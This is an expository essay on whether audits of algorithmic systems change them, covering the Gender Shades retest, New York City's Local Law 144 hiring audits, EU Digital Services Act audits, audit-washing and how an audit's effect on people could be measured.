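A safe harbour would protect auditors who follow agreed rules from lawsuits and account bans. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows rules for disclosing faults responsibly. They also asked companies to protect researchers from suspension, since a researcher testing whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice can look just like a user seeking it. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

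Companies could still favour friendly researchers if they decided who counted as acting in good faith. The paper therefore suggests letting independent bodies such as universities approve researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeals process. Voluntary promises are quicker to obtain than a law, but a company can withdraw them, as Twitter did with its free API.

Legal protection has made less progress. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have shielded researchers who used automated tools to collect public data from social media, provided they followed privacy safeguards. US senators introduced it in 2022 and 2023, but neither bill passed. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would have let researchers break digital locks to study bias and other faults in generative AI. It reasoned that companies hindered researchers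 mainly through their control over accounts, which a copyright exemption would not remove.

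## Whether audits change the systems they examine

Access and legal protection let auditors publish what they find, but companies can ignore the findings. Researchers can retest the system some months later, or trace what the company, courts and regulators did after the audit came out. Most retests measure outputs, so they can show that a system improved but not that it harms fewer people.

### Facial analysis after Gender Shades

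In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent IBM, Microsoft and Face++ their finding that commercial gender classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women. The press reported it seven weeks later. All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

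| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on all faces, 2017 → 2018 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% → 4.4% | 34.7% → 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% → 0.5% | 20.8% → 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% → 1.6% | 34.5% → 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested → 8.7% | Not tested → 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested → 6.6% | Not tested → 22.5% |

The named companies improved a great deal, and by 2018 all three did better than the two that the audit had not named. To isolate the effect of being named, though, a researcher would need to calculate:

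effect = change at named companies − change at unnamed companies

Nobody ran the test on Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so how much they changed afterward is unknown. If the whole industry was improving, the named companies might have made much of their progress without the audit.

The size of the improvements makes this less likely. To match IBM's fall of 17.7 percentage points, Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women would have had to be about 49% in 2017, roughly what random guessing between two answers would produce. Kairos would have needed about 40%, which is possible. To match Face++'s fall of 30.4 points, both would have had to do worse than guessing. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The audit therefore probably caused part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

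Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos for the comparison group because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so the publicity had reached at least one of the companies that audit had not named. If the publicity led Kairos to improve its product, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

A better score on these photographs may also not carry over to other uses. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. As part of its repairs, IBM also built a new set of training photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the consent of the people in them.

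Decisions that three companies made in June 2020 may have mattered more to people scanned by police. IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to police. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades for two years, but the companies acted just after nationwide protests against racism, so it is unclear how much the audit contributed.

### Which audits led to action

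Gender Shades is unusual in having had a retest. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examines the consequences of audits more widely. It covers 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and the work of selected newsrooms, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some audits led to results such as a fine, a redesigned product or a ban.

Journalists' audits had the most impact. Work by the American newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a settlement that made Facebook stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements. It also contributed to the end of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to assistance for people with developmental disabilities. Because the injunction stopped the cuts,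 it is closer to evidence of reduced harm than a better test score is.

Academic papers more often stopped at measurement. Among those that audited a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned bias and 14% mentioned accountability. Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits achieve more when auditors name a company and specify what it should change. The kind of auditor and the timing of the audit seemed to matter less.

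This advice is sensible, but the review can't show that journalists succeed more often than academics. It compares hundreds of academic papers with audits by a few organisations chosen partly because they are prominent, and their less successful audits are easy to overlook. Many of the successful audits also involved lawyers, regulators or a legal claim, and might have achieved nothing without them.

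Auditors also lack practical support. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on a catalogue of 390 tools and interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools. Most of the tools were for setting standards or evaluating systems. Only 45 helped auditors discover harms, and few helped them communicate results or campaign for changes. The auditors struggled to get reliable data and apply consistent standards, and they often had to build their own software. Better tools would save them time but could not make companies respond to their findings.

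### New York City's hiring law

A legislature can require audits instead of leaving them to volunteers. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for employers: hiring an independent auditor every year, publishing a summary of the results and telling candidates that they use such a tool.

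The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool puts forward. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of the group that scored above the median. Then:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool puts forward 90 of 300 white applicants (30%) and 50 of 200 Black applicants (25%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 25/30, or 0.83, just above the 0.80 threshold that the Barcelona hiring audit also used.

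Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 50 out of 300, and the ratio would fall to 0.56. If the tool selected them all, the Black selection rate would be 150 out of 300, or 50%. Black applicants would then be the most-selected group, with a ratio of 1, and the ratio for white applicants would be 30/50, or 0.60. Both cases are extreme, but they show that a ratio of 0.83 is weak evidence when many records are incomplete.

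The law sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law relies on publicity to make employers choose fairer tools and to let applicants avoid unfair ones.

### Few reports, and fewer conclusions

An audit can bring publicity only if its report is published, and few employers have published any. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

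The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. A missing report may mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has hidden an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell compliance from violation. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

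The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Withholding an audit may be rational, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $550,000 a year, whereas a published disparity could help applicants win a larger discrimination case.

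In *Auditing the Audits*, a later study that covered more audits, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits published up to November 2024.

| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.80 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the law's formula does not allow | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
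| No identifiable date on which the employer first used the tool | 86% |

The 53% is consistent with the earlier result because an audit reports many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is low. The missing records matter more. In the worst case, as in the example above, the true values of 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.80. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share below 0.80 would be 28%.

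Some audits provided no information about real hiring. The law allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Other audits pooled records from several employers, so a reader couldn't tell how the tool had treated applicants to any one employer.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would cover only part of the hiring process. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole decision, including what recruiters do with the software's output.

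### Enforcement in New York

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by DCI Consulting, which sells the audits that the law requires, says that state auditors examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. A State Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handled complaints inadequately and had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

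The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. These violations are only potential because the state auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But the gap suggests that the city found so few problems partly because it didn't look hard enough.

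Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, says that the department has since gained staff, money and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The city has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study could provide evidence about harm that impact ratios can't.

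It remains unclear whether Local Law 144 has made any hiring tool fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up audits for 13 of the 25 reports published in 2023, but the reports seldom showed whether the software had changed between audits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That change benefits New York candidates only if the company's recruiters are fairer than the software.

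### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much broader audits. Each very large platform or search engine must pay for a yearly audit of whether it meets its duties under the Act, and it chooses the auditor. The Act bars fees that depend on the result, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Birhane and colleagues class such auditors as internal because they work under contract to the company they examine.

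The reports published in late 2026 include at least one firm judgement against a client. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Pornhub had again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites, but FTI rejected the argument.

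An auditor can fail the company that pays it, but a failing rating doesn't always lead to change. One company that failed had received the same rating a year earlier and had not changed its policy. A platform that rejects an auditor's recommendation must publish its reasons, but the auditor can't force it to act.

The European Commission can fine companies. It fined X in 2025 for breaches that included restricting researchers' access to data, and later fined AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Regulators and paid auditors can agree, as EU officials and FTI did about age checks on Pornhub. A systematic comparison of their findings would need to check, for each duty, whether auditors had passed the companies that the Commission later penalised.

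The companies' own risk assessments, published alongside the audits, can differ sharply from outsiders' findings. In its assessment for 2026, X acknowledges that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as made elsewhere and brought to the platform. Outside auditors had counted such images among those that Grok itself posted on X, and the Commission is investigating the matter. Scott and Jahangir caution that the published documents do not establish whether platforms keep their users safe.

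### Audit-washing

Critics call the use of a weak audit as reassurance "audit-washing". HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, and set its scope. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the result. The company did announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, according to Birhane and colleagues.

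Audits under Local Law 144 have produced similar reassurances. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only invented data and marked every result green. Such an audit could be worse than none if it persuades an employer to stop checking or an applicant not to complain.

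Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2022, answered this criticism by calling for audits against clearly defined standards, compulsory disclosure of the main findings and some form of accreditation for auditors. Ojewale and colleagues note that only 7% of the 152 auditors in the 2022 survey used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

These reforms would deal with some of the faults in New York. A standard could forbid random scores, and an accreditation body could expel an auditor who used them. A public register of reports would make it harder to remove an unfavourable one. But a standard can also make a poor measure official. An auditor could follow Local Law 144 fully and still miss discrimination against older or disabled applicants, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

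Accreditation also doesn't change who pays the auditors. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013) with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own. For about half the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they examined cut their pollution.

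The experiment is good evidence that an auditor's independence can affect what a company does, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. AI audits may also be harder to recheck than chimney readings. A regulator could still choose the auditor, charge the company a fixed fee and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

### Measuring the effect on people

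A study of whether AI audits reduce harm could borrow the random assignment. Suppose a national regulator lists 60 cities that use software to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. It picks 30 at random for an audit this year and leaves the others until later. Before and after, it counts the needless investigations per 1,000 recipients:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
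| Cities with an audit | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Cities without one | 40 | 35 | −5 |

The estimated effect is −12 − (−5) = −7, or seven fewer needless investigations per 1,000 recipients. Unlike the Gender Shades retest, this study has a baseline for both groups, and cities were assigned to them at random.

The regulator would need a complete list of cities that use such software, which New York lacks for its employers. It would also have to keep counting needless investigations in cities that abandon their software after an audit. Amsterdam's caseworkers made biased mistakes too, so dropping a model does not necessarily spare people those investigations. Unaudited cities should not see the audited cities' results until the study ends, since they might fix the same faults and make the audits look less effective.

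Random assignment works poorly when only a few companies make the product, as with facial analysis or leading chatbots. Researchers could instead use internal records to check when a company found a fault and why it decided to fix it. For example, if IBM's engineers had finished their new classifier before Buolamwini and Gebru wrote to the company, the audit could not have caused the improvement, even if the new version came out soon afterwards.
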